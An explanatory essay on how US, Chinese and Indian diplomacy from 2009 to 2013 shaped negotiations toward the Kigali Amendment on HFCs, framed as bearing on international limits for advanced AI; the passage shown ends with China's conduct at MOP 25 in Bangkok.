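# How US, Chinese and Indian diplomacy opened the way to the Kigali Amendment, and what it says about AI limits

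## What HFCs are, and why an amendment was blocked from 2009 to 2013

The Kigali Amendment is an October 2016 agreement to cut the production and use of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases used as coolants in refrigerators and air conditioners that warm the climate strongly when they escape. It amends the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty under which governments have phased out nearly all the chemicals known to deplete the ozone layer. HFCs do not deplete ozone, and the parties to the Protocol argued for seven years over whether it should control them. For much of the first four years, a minority of governments kept proposals to do so out of formal negotiation. In June 2013 the presidents of the United States and China reached an understanding on HFCs, and accounts differ on how much of the later progress it explains. How much it explains bears on the open question of whether the great powers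 must reach a deal among themselves before an existing treaty can set binding limits on advanced AI systems.

### The gases, and why an ozone treaty

The ozone layer shields life on Earth from ultraviolet radiation. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were the standard coolants for decades, break it down. Industry replaced them first with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which deplete ozone less, and then with HFCs, which don't deplete it. In 2007 the parties to the Protocol agreed to phase out HCFCs sooner than planned. Developed countries were to stop producing and using them by 2020, while developing countries were to freeze their use by 2013 and stop by 2030.

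That decision pushed manufacturers towards HFCs, according to *Summary report, 4–8 November 2009* (2009) by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental talks. Some HFCs warm the climate thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. By 2012 the treaty's scientific panel was reporting that the amount of HFCs in the atmosphere was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year. *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a draft briefing by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) for the amendment's tenth anniversary, attributes 91 per cent of HFC emissions in 2020 to refrigeration, air conditioning and heat pumps. It also cites a projection that without the amendment yearly emissions would have risen from the equivalent of 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050.

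The climate problem had thus grown out of the ozone treaty's success. Supporters of an amendment argued that the parties had a duty to deal with the consequences because they had promoted HFCs as the replacement. The supporters found a legal basis in the 1985 Vienna Convention, the Protocol's parent treaty, which obliges governments to prevent harm from activities that modify or are likely to modify the ozone layer.

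They also argued that the Montreal Protocol was the more practical treaty for controlling HFCs. The gases already fell under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (the climate convention) and its Kyoto Protocol, but those agreements deal with emissions. The Montreal Protocol limits production and consumption, so governments can act on chemical plants and imports without tracing every leaking appliance. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 12–16 November 2012* (2012), Micronesia's delegates added that the Kyoto Protocol treats greenhouse gases as a basket, so a government can meet its target by cutting whichever gas is cheapest to cut, and HFCs might never be that gas.

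### How the Protocol changes

Because the Protocol did not yet cover HFCs, adding them required an amendment, which enters into force only after a set number of governments have ratified it. The parties can use an "adjustment", which takes effect automatically, to tighten the timetable for a chemical that the Protocol already covers.

A proposal goes first to the Open-ended Working Group, a session of all parties, usually held mid-year, that prepares for the yearly Meeting of the Parties (MOP). The MOP opens with several days of talks among officials and ends with a high-level segment, where the parties adopt decisions. Delegates seldom draft text in plenary. When an item is contested, the chairs send it to a contact group, a smaller formal negotiation with its own co-chairs. In practice, a proposal that never gets a contact group does not advance.

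Parties have a right to vote, but they work by consensus, and they need it to adopt the agenda, set up a contact group and forward a text. A few delegations can therefore stop a proposal before anyone asks how many governments favour it. At MOP 24 in 2012, for example, an informal group agreed on a draft about voluntary sharing of policy information. India, which had not joined the group, opposed forwarding even this. The US delegate complained that countries could stay out of a discussion and still block its result. India's delegate answered that nobody was obliged to attend an informal group.

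Article 5 of the Protocol gives developing countries later deadlines, so diplomats call them Article 5 parties. Since 1990 the Multilateral Fund has covered the agreed extra costs of their compliance. Developed countries pay for the fund and refill it every three years, and the parties set the refill for 2012 to 2014 at $450 million. Any new obligation for Article 5 parties therefore raises the question of who will pay for it.

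### Four years of proposals

Mauritius and the Federated States of Micronesia made the first proposal for an amendment. The working group took it up in Geneva in July 2009, and a contact group discussed it at length, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 15–18 July 2009* (2009). Eight more small island states co-sponsored it before the meeting closed, and delegates left in good spirits. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), which publishes the Bulletin, reported that most parties now expected action under both the ozone and the climate treaties.

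The United States, Canada and Mexico brought their own proposal to MOP 21 that November, in Port Ghalib, Egypt. (Chronologies often date the North American proposal to 2010, when the three countries resubmitted it.) A contact group also met there, but it held what delegates called a conceptual discussion and did not take up the text. On the third day the US delegation withdrew the proposal. IISD (2009) attributes the withdrawal to objections from China, India and several Arab countries. The sponsors then tried to put some of their language into a decision on substitutes for HCFCs, and Egypt's environment minister secured agreement on the decision by deleting every mention of HFCs. Thirty-seven governments signed a separate, non-binding declaration on substitutes with a high warming effect.

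Resistance hardened during 2010. In June the working group still set up a contact group on HFCs, which met twice, according to IISD. At MOP 22 in Bangkok that November, the North American and Micronesian proposals were on the agenda, but Venezuela objected to a contact group, and Brazil and China would accept only informal consultations. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 8–12 November 2010* (2010), the US delegation briefly introduced its proposal to the informal group, several parties objected to discussing it, and the group turned to Brazil's request for a study of what was replacing HCFCs.

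Accounts of MOP 23, held in Bali in 2011, are inconsistent. In its report on the following year's meeting, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin wrote that India and others had blocked any discussion in Bali, but its later chronologies mention a discussion that ended without agreement. Both accounts indicate that no text advanced. In 2012 the working group again failed to agree on a contact group, and IISD names India, Cuba, China and Brazil among the governments that said HFCs fell outside the treaty. Micronesia's delegate replied that it would be "immoral" to pass the problem to the climate convention.

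At MOP 24 in Geneva that November, 21 delegations asked for a contact group, among them the European Union, Japan, Nigeria, Bangladesh and Russia. Argentina, India, Cuba, Uruguay, Malaysia, Bahrain, China and others refused. One participant put the amendment's supporters at 106 parties, more than half the membership. After four years of proposals, the talks made some progress when the opponents accepted the chair's offer of an informal discussion group. They agreed on the understanding that "co-conveners" would lead it, a title they considered less formal than "co-chairs".

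### The grounds of the objections

Opponents most often argued that HFCs belonged under the climate convention because they are greenhouse gases and do not deplete ozone. At MOP 22, India's delegates accused the sponsors of trying to merge the ozone and climate regimes. South Africa's delegation explained the larger stake behind this legal argument in 2012. A phase-down would give developing countries quantified targets for a greenhouse gas for the first time, if only in one sector. The climate treaties had so far left such targets to developed countries, on the principle that states have common but differentiated responsibilities. One delegate asked why a country with little enthusiasm for the Kyoto Protocol now wanted ambitious climate measures by the back door. The description fits the United States, which never ratified Kyoto.

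Jurisdiction may not have been the only reason for the opposition. China and India were important producers of HCFC-22, a coolant whose manufacture gives off HFC-23 as a waste gas, and under the Kyoto Protocol their companies could earn saleable carbon credits for destroying that gas. In 2009 the Earth Negotiations Bulletin inferred that both countries might gain from leaving HFCs to the climate regime. It also relayed reports that India's negotiators had opposed discussing HFCs at climate talks in Barcelona, held the same week as MOP 21, because the ozone meeting was already discussing them. If these second-hand reports are right, India was using each forum as a reason to avoid the subject in the other. The jurisdictional view was not limited to developing countries, since the European Union had also preferred the climate regime in July 2009, before changing its position by November.

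Many governments that had no credits to protect worried about cost. In 2007, developing countries had agreed to phase out HCFCs faster on a promise of stable and sufficient funding, and by 2009 several were complaining that the Multilateral Fund had not provided it. They feared that a second phase-out, for HFCs, would take money from the HCFC phase-out, which their industries had hardly begun. Argentina objected in 2010 that the Protocol's resources were limited.

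Another obstacle was the lack of substitutes, which the Gulf states pressed hardest. Kuwait, Oman, Jordan and Yemen asked in 2009 what would work in very hot countries, and Qatar's delegates were still saying in 2012 that clear alternatives did not exist. The substitutes had drawbacks in every country. Hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), newer coolants with little warming effect, fit existing equipment with small changes, but a few companies hold the patents. Propane and ammonia are cheap and unpatented, but manufacturers must redesign equipment to use them, and propane is flammable. Some delegates suspected that the sponsors were serving DuPont, Honeywell and other firms that stood to profit from the switch. India's delegates pointed to the large sums their own industry had invested in chemicals that richer countries now wanted to retire.

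The sponsors proposed a phase-down, which would let some HFC use continue permanently, because some sectors lacked substitutes. They also noted that the parties could adjust the schedule later. This partly answered the objections, addressing the technical one better than the financial one.

### Why China and India mattered most

Under consensus, Cuba could block a contact group as effectively as China could. But an amendment binds only the governments that ratify it, and one without China and India would have achieved little. In *Growing Apart*, a study based on interviews with participants in the talks, Yang (2023) calls them the world's two largest producers of HFCs. Yang puts their combined share of HFC emissions at 80 per cent and China's share of world production at two thirds, so a phase-down without China would have left out most of the world's production.

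The two governments also coordinated their positions from 2009, and China's delegates supported roughly half of India's interventions. Yang finds that they supported none at MOP 25 in October 2013. The break was not yet complete, however. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 21–25 October 2013* (2013) records that China still spoke against a contact group at that meeting, and Yang elsewhere dates the end of the partnership to Kigali in 2016.

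There were small signs of movement before any summit. Some observers at MOP 24 thought that China, with its export industries, was looking more closely at HFCs. Another participant there predicted that India would move quickly once its companies no longer feared losing their home market. The Gulf states held out longer than either country. Sawant writes in *Amending the Montreal Protocol* that Saudi Arabia's delegates contested the agenda itself when the working group met in Bangkok in April 2015.

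The table lists these meetings alongside the leaders' statements and the later negotiations. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–14 October 2016* (2016) gives the sequence of those negotiations.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2009 | Working group, Geneva: a contact group discusses the proposal by Mauritius and Micronesia |
| November 2009 | MOP 21, Port Ghalib: the United States, Canada and Mexico table a proposal and withdraw it |
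| June 2010 | Working group: a contact group on HFCs meets twice |
| November 2010 | MOP 22, Bangkok: both proposals return; opponents allow only an informal group |
| 2011 | MOP 23, Bali: no agreement |
| November 2012 | MOP 24, Geneva: opponents refuse a contact group; an informal discussion group meets |
| June 2013 | Presidents Obama and Xi agree at Sunnylands, California, to work together on HFCs |
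| September 2013 | Leaders of the G20, the group of major economies, issue a statement that covers HFCs |
| October 2013 | MOP 25, Bangkok: India tries to strike the amendments from the agenda; a discussion group meets |
| May 2014 | Narendra Modi becomes India's prime minister; India's position shifts later that year |
| 2014 | MOP 26, Paris: parties schedule a workshop and an extra working-group session on HFCs |
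| April 2015 | Working group, Bangkok: India now has its own phase-down proposal |
| November 2015 | MOP 27, Dubai: parties set up a contact group and adopt the Dubai pathway, a plan to negotiate an amendment in 2016 |
| July 2016 | Vienna: parties begin work on four rival proposals |
| October 2016 | MOP 28, Kigali: parties adopt the amendment |

One explanation of the shift after 2012 is that heads of government, beginning at Sunnylands, settled the matter themselves, bypassing their ozone delegations. Yang instead emphasizes domestic industry and politics, and argues that China's exporters had reasons to move away from HFCs that India's producers, who sold to their home market, lacked. The treaty's own negotiators may also have been decisive, because they kept the proposals alive through the refusals and then built a process in which the opponents were willing to bargain.

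## The case that leaders' deals opened the way: Sunnylands and the G20 in 2013

On 8 June 2013, at the Sunnylands estate in California, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed to work together to phase down HFCs. The White House's *United States and China Agree to Work Together on Phase Down* called this "an important new step to confront global climate change". The Institute for Governance & Sustainable Development (IGSD) had long promoted the Montreal Protocol as a fast way to limit warming. Its head, Durwood Zaelke, went further than the White House and called the phase-down "all but inevitable" in IGSD's *US and China Agree to Use Montreal Protocol* (2013). Andrew Steer, president of the World Resources Institute, argued in its *U.S.-China Agreement on HFCs a "Breakthrough" on Climate Change* that climate change "demands the attention of heads of state". When the G20 leaders endorsed a similar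 text in September, Zaelke credited the Obama administration with moving climate policy "to the leader level, where it belongs", in IGSD's *G-20 countries join US and China to support phasing down HFCs* (2013).

### How the deal was supposed to work

The argument starts from the consensus rule. More than 100 governments supported action on HFCs by mid-2013, and IGSD named only China, India and Brazil as blocking it. The list was incomplete, since Argentina, Cuba, Malaysia and others had also refused a contact group in 2012, but it included the largest economies among the opponents. In the Associated Press' *US-China climate deal was long in the works*, David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a US environmental group, described China as "the biggest kid on the block" and thought the three had been sticking together. A government that objects alongside the world's largest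 HFC producer runs little risk of isolation. If China changed sides, India and Brazil would have to continue their opposition without it, and the Associated Press reported that they were expected to follow China.

The deal was also supposed to change what companies expected. Melanie Hart's *China's Shifting Stance on Hydrofluorocarbons* (2013), written for the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argued four days after the summit that Chinese chemical firms would stop building HFC plants and invest in newer coolants once they believed a global phase-down was coming. That investment would weaken the objection that HFCs had no substitutes. US manufacturers of cooling equipment wanted certainty too, and their trade association told the Associated Press that they would accept short-term costs to get it. Stephen Andersen, IGSD's research director and a founding co-chair of the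 Protocol's technology panel, argued in IGSD's *China and the United States Pledge to Use the Strengths* (2013) that coordinated schedules would protect firms that had given up HFCs from competitors still selling the old equipment.

The working group met in Bangkok in late June, and according to Doniger, in *Global Leaders Agree to Phase Out Heat-Trapping Chemical*, all countries, including the former holdouts, began productive discussions. He concluded that the June deal had broken "the logjam". But the campaigners expected an amendment far too soon. NRDC's *U.S.-China Breakthrough on Curbing Super Greenhouse Gases Called HFCs* suggested that the parties might conclude one as early as October 2013, and by September Doniger expected one in 2014. The parties took until October 2016. Andersen had been more cautious. He too considered a phase-down all but inevitable, but he expected hard negotiating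 and pointed out that India had not yet signalled support for the US and Chinese position.

### The Sunnylands text

The presidents' agreement on HFCs is a single sentence. China's foreign ministry also published it, in Chinese and English, as NRDC noted at the time, so both governments endorsed the wording.

The presidents agreed to "work together and with other countries" to "phase down the production and consumption of HFCs". The US thereby gained China's acceptance of the kind of control that the Montreal Protocol applies. It is hard to measure how much China gave up, because the sentence has no baseline, percentage or date. The promise to work together also put no duty on China to cut its own output.

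They would do so through "multilateral approaches that include using the expertise and institutions of the Montreal Protocol". The United States had got the treaty named. China had argued for four years that the ozone treaty was the wrong place for HFCs, and its president now accepted a role for it. But "include" left room for other forums, and the sentence referred loosely to "expertise and institutions" without mentioning an amendment. The White House mentioned the proposed North American amendment only in the background notes to its release. Hart observed that nobody yet knew whether China would back that proposal, offer another or prefer a different forum. The reference to institutions also suited China financially, because a government that accepted them could expect to be paid through them. Andersen's list of the institutions included the Multilateral Fund, the treaty's secretariat,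 its scientific and technical panels and the national ozone offices it supports.

The last clause keeps HFCs within the climate convention and its Kyoto Protocol "for accounting and reporting of emissions". This addressed the objection that the sponsors were trying to merge the two regimes, and it let China tell other developing countries that HFCs remained a climate matter. The clause required no concession from the United States, because the North American proposal already left reporting under the climate treaties unchanged. It may have helped the US case, since it suggests that governments could count emissions under the climate treaties and cut production under the Montreal Protocol. But it did not quite settle the matter, and Hart expected some Chinese officials to go on arguing that the climate convention should be the main forum.

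The clause also left South Africa's concern about quantified targets for developing countries unresolved, because it does not specify who must make cuts, how large the cuts must be or who pays for them.

### The 90-gigatonne claim

The White House said in its release that a global phase-down could avoid some 90 gigatonnes (billion tonnes) of carbon dioxide equivalent by 2050, about two years of the world's greenhouse gas emissions at the time. Newspapers and campaigners repeated the figure widely, and IGSD rounded it up to 100. Hart cites papers by the US Environmental Protection Agency, including its summary of the North American proposal, and adds an estimate that the amendment would avoid half a degree Celsius of warming by the end of the century.

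The number assumes a full worldwide phase-down. The presidents had not agreed on a schedule, so the Sunnylands agreement did not by itself secure any specific saving. The World Resources Institute cited an estimate of 16.5 billion tonnes saved through 2030. If both figures are right, more than four fifths of the saving would come in the following two decades and would depend on dates and percentages that the parties had yet to negotiate.

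A later projection makes 90 gigatonnes look too high as an estimate of avoided emissions. UNEP's anniversary briefing puts HFC emissions without the amendment at 1.45 gigatonnes in 2020 and 4.26 gigatonnes in 2050. If they had risen in a straight line, the total for those years would be roughly 86 gigatonnes, or less if growth had started slowly and sped up. Adding 1.45 gigatonnes for each year from 2013 to 2020 brings the total to about 96 gigatonnes, and even that overstates the total because emissions were growing before 2020. To avoid 90 of those gigatonnes, governments would have had to eliminate almost all HFC emissions immediately, which no proposal aimed to do.

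Part of the difference comes from the forecasts. The White House warned that HFC emissions could approach 20 per cent of carbon dioxide emissions by 2050 if nobody acted. UNEP's 4.26 billion tonnes would reach that share only if carbon dioxide emissions fell to about 21 billion tonnes a year, so US officials were assuming much faster growth in HFCs. They may also have counted avoided production rather than avoided emissions, and some of that gas would have stayed inside equipment well after 2050. Either way, the phase-down was among the larger climate measures then available, but 90 gigatonnes is an upper-end forecast.

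### How officials prepared the deal

Thomas Donilon, Obama's national security adviser, told reporters that the two governments had done most of the work on the agreement before the summit, as Holland and Eckert (2013) reported for Reuters. An administration official told the Associated Press that Secretary of State John Kerry had started the process on a visit to Beijing in April. Kerry sent Todd Stern, the US climate envoy, back to China about two weeks before the summit, and in the final week the two sides settled the wording in video conferences and phone calls.

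The leaders themselves contributed authority, and Hart's analysis explains why China needed it. Two Chinese agencies shared responsibility for HFCs, and neither could act alone. The environment ministry led China's delegations to the Montreal Protocol through its Foreign Economic Cooperation Office, but it had no power to regulate HFCs at home. It also ranked too low to confront the state-owned chemical companies, which had invested in HFC plants and lobbied against an amendment. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the country's main economic planning agency, had the rank and the legal authority, because it regulated greenhouse gases and represented China in climate talks. But it did not lead on the Montreal Protocol, and its officials generally opposed taking on a climate commitment in a forum that another agency ran. In Hart's view, this stalemate let the chemical industry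 more or less dictate China's international position.

Hart considered the reservation about the climate convention the only way to bring the NDRC on board, since it tied the new commitment to the treaty that agency was responsible for. The clause thus resolved a dispute between two Chinese bureaucracies and required no sacrifice from the United States. Hart also thought that once the agreement had a presidential signature, the chemical companies could still delay progress but no longer had the political weight to stop it.

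### Why China was ready in June 2013

Hart's account partly supports the case for leaders' deals, but she found that China's policy had begun to shift well before the summit. The State Council, China's cabinet, had instructed the NDRC to step up control of HFC emissions under its greenhouse gas plan for 2011 to 2015. The commission had started to count HFCs when deciding which technologies qualified as "low-carbon" and so for subsidies. According to Chinese industry experts whom Hart cites, it was also warning chemical companies that it would not tolerate a continued refusal to discuss a phase-down. Xie Zhenhua, the official in charge of climate policy at the commission, had earlier been environment minister and had carried out China's previous phase-outs under the Montreal Protocol. He now worked for the agency that could overrule the treaty's opponents.

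The United States, Japan and the European Union were all discussing national restrictions on HFCs, and Chinese air conditioner makers would have to meet those standards to sell there, whatever their own government did. One international timetable would be easier for them to plan around than several national ones. NRDC's *Why Phasing Down HFCs under the Montreal Protocol is Good for China* made a similar case for car coolants and pointed to a plant that DuPont and a Shanghai company had built in China to supply an HFO.

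Money may also have played a part. European companies had been meeting their emission limits partly by buying credits that Chinese plants earned for destroying HFC-23. The credits sold for up to 70 times what the destruction cost. Clare Perry of the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group in London, told the Associated Press that the Chinese government had taken more than $1 billion from this trade through a 65 per cent tax. The European Union stopped accepting the credits on 1 May 2013, about five weeks before Sunnylands. The Associated Press concluded that Chinese firms had lost an incentive to keep HFC production high, which is slightly wrong because the credits rewarded the production of HCFC-22. The change mattered to the HFC talks because China now gained much less from keeping HFCs under the climate treaties. However, the only evidence for a link is that the timing fits,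 and Hart does not mention the credits among her reasons.

Press reports confused HFCs with HCFCs more seriously when they described a second payment. The Multilateral Fund had promised China this money for ending HCFC production, as the official announcement, UNEP's *UN to Support China to Phase out Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2013), shows. UNEP gave the total as up to $380 million, including $95 million over the first four years. UN News' *UN to support China in ending production of ozone-depleting substances by 2030* put it at up to $385 million, also for HCFCs. But Agence France-Presse's *US, China agree to end 'super greenhouse gases'* (2013) reported that China had agreed in April to end HFC production by 2030 as part of a $385 million aid package, and the Associated Press described the same money as a payment for bringing in alternatives to HFCs. The Fund's 2016 report to the parties,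 published by UNEP, still lists an "HCFC production phase-out management plan", the name UNEP had used for the Chinese programme.

The award therefore paid China nothing to give up HFCs, and could even have raised demand for them as replacements for HCFCs. If the award helped at Sunnylands, it did so indirectly. China, which made 92 per cent of the HCFCs produced in developing countries, now had a large funding commitment, which gave its government more reason to believe that the Fund would also pay for a later HFC phase-down.

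### The second Obama–Xi text

The presidents met again on 6 September 2013, during the G20 summit in St Petersburg. They repeated the Sunnylands sentence and added two more, published in the White House's *United States and China Reach Agreement on Phase Down of HFCs*. As "a next step", they called for an open-ended contact group, which any party could join. They also stated a "firm commitment" to agree on a multilateral solution with other countries.

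This was a clear advance for the United States. China and others had refused a contact group in 2012, and Doniger read the term as "diplomatic code" for Chinese readiness to negotiate the terms of an amendment. The text also now included the word "amendment", which had been missing in June.

The amendment came last, however, in the list of things the contact group was to consider, after financial and technology support for developing countries, cost effectiveness, the safety of substitutes and environmental benefits. Developing countries had been raising most of these issues as objections since 2009. China's delegates could now enter a negotiation in which money and technology were on the agenda from the start, and China had promised only that the group would "consider" an amendment. The White House claimed more than this in its headline, which announced that the two countries had reached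 agreement on a phase-down. It also wrote in its summary that the presidents had agreed to "establish" a contact group, which only the parties to the Protocol could do.

Six weeks after the St Petersburg meeting, at MOP 25 in Bangkok, China's delegates spoke against setting up a contact group, a step their president had just endorsed. India's refusal there went further. The parties did not set up a contact group until November 2015, more than two years later. Hart had warned in June that Beijing needed to decide whether the NDRC or the environment ministry would handle the negotiations, and that unsettled question may explain the contradiction. Whatever the reason, a joint statement by two presidents did not reliably change what one of their own delegations did in the treaty's meetings.

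### The G20 paragraph

On the same day, the leaders of the G20 endorsed the phase-down in paragraph 101 of their declaration. The wording of G20 (2013) is close to the Sunnylands sentence, with the same reference to the Protocol's expertise and institutions and the same reservation about accounting and reporting, but it is weaker in other respects. The leaders agreed to "support complementary initiatives", whereas the Sunnylands sentence was an agreement to work together on a phase-down. The paragraph opens with their commitment to the climate convention, so it presents action under the Montreal Protocol as an addition to the climate talks. The leaders also made the phase-down depend on "the examination of economically viable and technically feasible alternatives", so a government that believed it had no affordable or safe substitute could sign and go on objecting. The paragraph does not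 mention an amendment, a contact group or funding.

The list of signatories was more impressive than the wording. The White House's *United States, China, and Leaders of G-20 Countries Announce Historic Progress* names all the members of the G20, including India, Brazil, Argentina, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, and six non-members: Ethiopia, Spain, Senegal, Brunei, Kazakhstan and Singapore. IGSD pointed out that Argentina, Brazil and Saudi Arabia had previously been unwilling to support an amendment, and Zaelke concluded that the agreement left "little if any opposition". Doniger thought all the large industrial countries, including India and Brazil, were now "on the same page".

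Both men read too much into it. The leaders had supported using the Protocol's institutions, but that did not mean any of them had accepted an amendment. India's delegates resisted in Bangkok the following month, and Saudi Arabia's were still contesting the agenda in April 2015. Cuba, Uruguay, Malaysia and Bahrain, which had refused a contact group in 2012, were outside the G20. They had signed nothing in St Petersburg and could still withhold consensus. But after September 2013 a G20 government could no longer easily argue that the ozone treaty had no role in dealing with HFCs, because its own leader had accepted in writing that it did. Such a government could still object on grounds of cost and technology, which the G20 paragraph left room for.

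### US–China statements from 2014 to 2016

Obama and Xi returned to HFCs in later joint statements, and their commitments became more specific.

| Date | What the leaders agreed on HFCs |
|---|---|
| 8 June 2013 (Obama and Xi) | To work towards a phase-down, using the Montreal Protocol's expertise and institutions |
| 6 September 2013 (Obama and Xi) | The same, plus a contact group that would consider an amendment among other issues |
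| 6 September 2013 (G20 and six other states) | To support such a phase-down, based on an examination of alternatives |
| November 2014 (Obama and Xi) | To cooperate more closely on starting to phase down HFCs with a high warming effect |
| 31 March 2016 (Obama and Xi) | To achieve an amendment during 2016, following the Dubai pathway |
| 3 September 2016 (Obama and Xi) | To reach an ambitious amendment that year, with an early freeze date and more funding |

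The 2014 announcement was mainly about national climate targets. In the White House's *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change and Clean Energy Cooperation* (2014), the United States pledged to cut its emissions by 26 to 28 per cent from 2005 levels by 2025, and China pledged that its carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030. The two governments also promised technical cooperation on alternatives to HFCs, according to ACHR News (2014), an air-conditioning trade paper. This was practical help for companies that had to switch, and it matched the concern about substitutes on the previous September's list.

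The joint statement of March 2016 marks a larger change. In the text published by the White House, the presidents committed themselves to a successful outcome that year on an HFC amendment under the Montreal Protocol. The amendment was now the goal rather than the last item for discussion, and the HFC clause carries no reservation about the climate convention. But the treaty's negotiators had adopted the Dubai pathway four months earlier, so the presidents were supporting a plan the parties had already made, whereas in 2013 the two leaders had called for a step the parties were refusing to take.

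In September 2016, five weeks before the Kigali meeting, the two countries agreed on more specific aims. They would work for an early freeze date, an ambitious schedule and increased financial support, according to the White House's *U.S.-China Cooperation on Climate Change* (2016). US officials argued that the freeze date would largely determine whether the amendment could avoid as much as half a degree of warming. The deal again served both sides, offering earlier limits for the United States and more money for developing countries. In the accompanying joint statement, the White House's *United States-China Climate Change Cooperation Outcomes* (2016), both governments traced their climate partnership back to Sunnylands and said their own leadership had "galvanized global action". They were judging their own work, and they chiefly had the Paris climate agreement in mind.

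China kept to the 2016 commitment. According to the White House summary, it joined the large majority of developing countries at Kigali in accepting a freeze by 2024 and a cut of 80 per cent by 2045. IGSD's *To Address Near-Term Warming, U.S. and China Vow to Cooperate on HFCs* (2021) reports that Kerry and Xie, who had both worked on the issue in 2013, met again as climate envoys in Shanghai in April 2021 and pledged to implement the phase-down. India, which had signed the G20 paragraph in the same month as Brazil and China, was not in the group that accepted a freeze by 2024.

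## US–India talks, from the refusal in Bangkok to the 2016 pledge

US officials pressed India separately from China, and won much less from India in the first year. Vice President Joe Biden promoted the proposed amendment during a visit to India in July 2013, according to IGSD's *Vice President Biden Keeps HFCs at Top of US Geo-Political Agenda* (2013). According to the Indian daily The Hindu, Todd Stern met Indian officials after the G20 summit in September and told them to agree to talks on HFCs under the Montreal Protocol before Prime Minister Manmohan Singh travelled to Washington. He warned that Obama would otherwise raise the matter with Singh directly, and pointed to the G20 text, which Singh had just signed.

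### The Obama–Singh statement

Obama and Singh met on 27 September 2013. In the White House's *U.S.-India Joint Statement* (2013), they agreed "to immediately convene the India-U.S. Task Force" on HFCs, which would "discuss" several approaches, including a phase-down that used the Montreal Protocol's institutions. They also repeated the G20 sentence supporting such a phase-down almost word for word, including its condition about viable and feasible alternatives.

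The statement sets no deadline for the task force and does not mention a contact group or an amendment, although Obama and Xi had named both three weeks earlier. Yang describes the result as an agreement to consider regulating HFCs under the Protocol, rather than to accept regulation. This fairly describes the first passage, but in the second Singh went further, endorsing a phase-down through the Protocol's institutions for the second time in a month.

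The Hindu reported that India's foreign and environment ministries had refused to start talks under the Protocol immediately, and that India had offered an early meeting of the task force instead. The newspaper described India as "only buying time". The government would have to relax its position before that autumn's treaty meetings if the task force reached agreement by the end of October, but it might gain another year or two by holding out. A quick agreement was unlikely because, by the newspaper's count, the task force had existed for about four years without settling even basic principles.

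Campaigners were more hopeful, and NRDC's *India and the United States Make Progress on HFC Super-Pollutants* welcomed the statement as a step towards ending the stand-off. It also cited a September declaration in which ministers from the BASIC countries (Brazil, South Africa, India and China) said HFCs "should be dealt with through relevant multilateral fora" under the principles of the climate convention. NRDC called this "diplomatic code" for going ahead under the Montreal Protocol. But the ministers had not named the Protocol, and India could have agreed to the same wording at any time since 2009.

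### MOP 25 in Bangkok

MOP 25 opened on 21 October, less than four weeks after Singh's visit. When the co-chair asked delegates to adopt the agenda, India's head of delegation, A. Duraisamy, asked him to delete the item on the HFC amendments. According to Radhakrishnan's report for the Indian magazine Down To Earth, *Montreal Protocol Meeting (MOP 25)*, Duraisamy repeated India's view that HFCs fell outside the treaty and added that the parties had already discussed them many times without agreeing. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Cuba and Libya supported him. The United States, the European Union, Mexico and several African governments wanted to keep the item, and it stayed on the agenda.

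India's delegates also cited the new agreement with Washington as a reason to wait, although Singh had promised to convene the task force immediately. In the official record of the meeting, which Yang quotes, they argued that it would be "premature to discuss any action" until the task force had formed and finished its work. They spoke as if the task force did not yet exist, but Yang traces a joint technical task force to a workshop in February 2011, where Indian and US participants had planned to have its report ready by that August.

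The next day, the parties argued over whether to set up a contact group. Japan, the European Union, the African Group, Bangladesh and several Pacific islands wanted one. Mexico, the United States and Canada tried to lower the stakes by promising that the group would only answer questions about the proposals, not negotiate or adopt an amendment. Twelve governments still opposed it, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin: Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Bahrain, Iran, Venezuela, Oman, Argentina, Brazil, Libya, Indonesia, the United Arab Emirates and China. India and Cuba again rejected the Protocol's jurisdiction outright.

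India, Saudi Arabia, China, Brazil, Argentina and Indonesia had all endorsed the G20 text less than seven weeks earlier, but they were now resisting the usual first step towards carrying it out.

Radhakrishnan reports that South Africa broke with the other BASIC countries and called for a contact group. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin instead records that South Africa's delegate asked whether an amendment would remove HFCs from the climate convention, and wanted the parties to identify new funding and technology before developing countries accepted binding targets. The two accounts are compatible, because Ethiopia had requested a contact group on behalf of the African Group, to which South Africa belongs. South Africa still had the concerns it had raised in 2012 but was now willing to negotiate over them.

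### China's conduct at the meeting

Reports differ on what China did in Bangkok. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin lists China among the opponents of a contact group, while Radhakrishnan writes that it asked for a discussion group, whose talks would not bind the parties. NRDC's *Mixed Signals and Missed Opportunities as India Puts the Brakes* blames India for leading the opposition and credits China and Brazil with flexibility.

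These accounts mostly describe different moments of the week. China refused a contact group on the amendments, but the Bulletin does not list it among the governments that supported India's attempt to delete the agenda item. On the third day the parties argued over a European proposal to study the costs and benefits of an HFC phase-down. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 23 October 2013* (2013) lists Malaysia, India, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Brazil and Cuba, but not China, as opposing a contact group on that proposal. NRDC's description therefore fits China better than Brazil.

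In the discussion group, China's delegate supported further study of substitutes and thought hydrocarbons such as propane could work in hot climates if there was a recognised safety standard. She raised concerns about the Multilateral Fund's procedures and wanted a clear message on HFCs from the climate convention. According to Down To Earth's *Montreal Protocol meeting ends; nations agree to study HFCs further*, she complained that leaders had made a political statement on HFCs but that "a strong commitment from developed countries on financial assistance" was still missing. In the high-level segment, China said it was willing to work towards a multilateral phase-down. It had accepted the aim but was holding back formal talks, apparently because it first wanted assurances about money and the legal position. India had not yet conceded that the Protocol was the right place for the talks.

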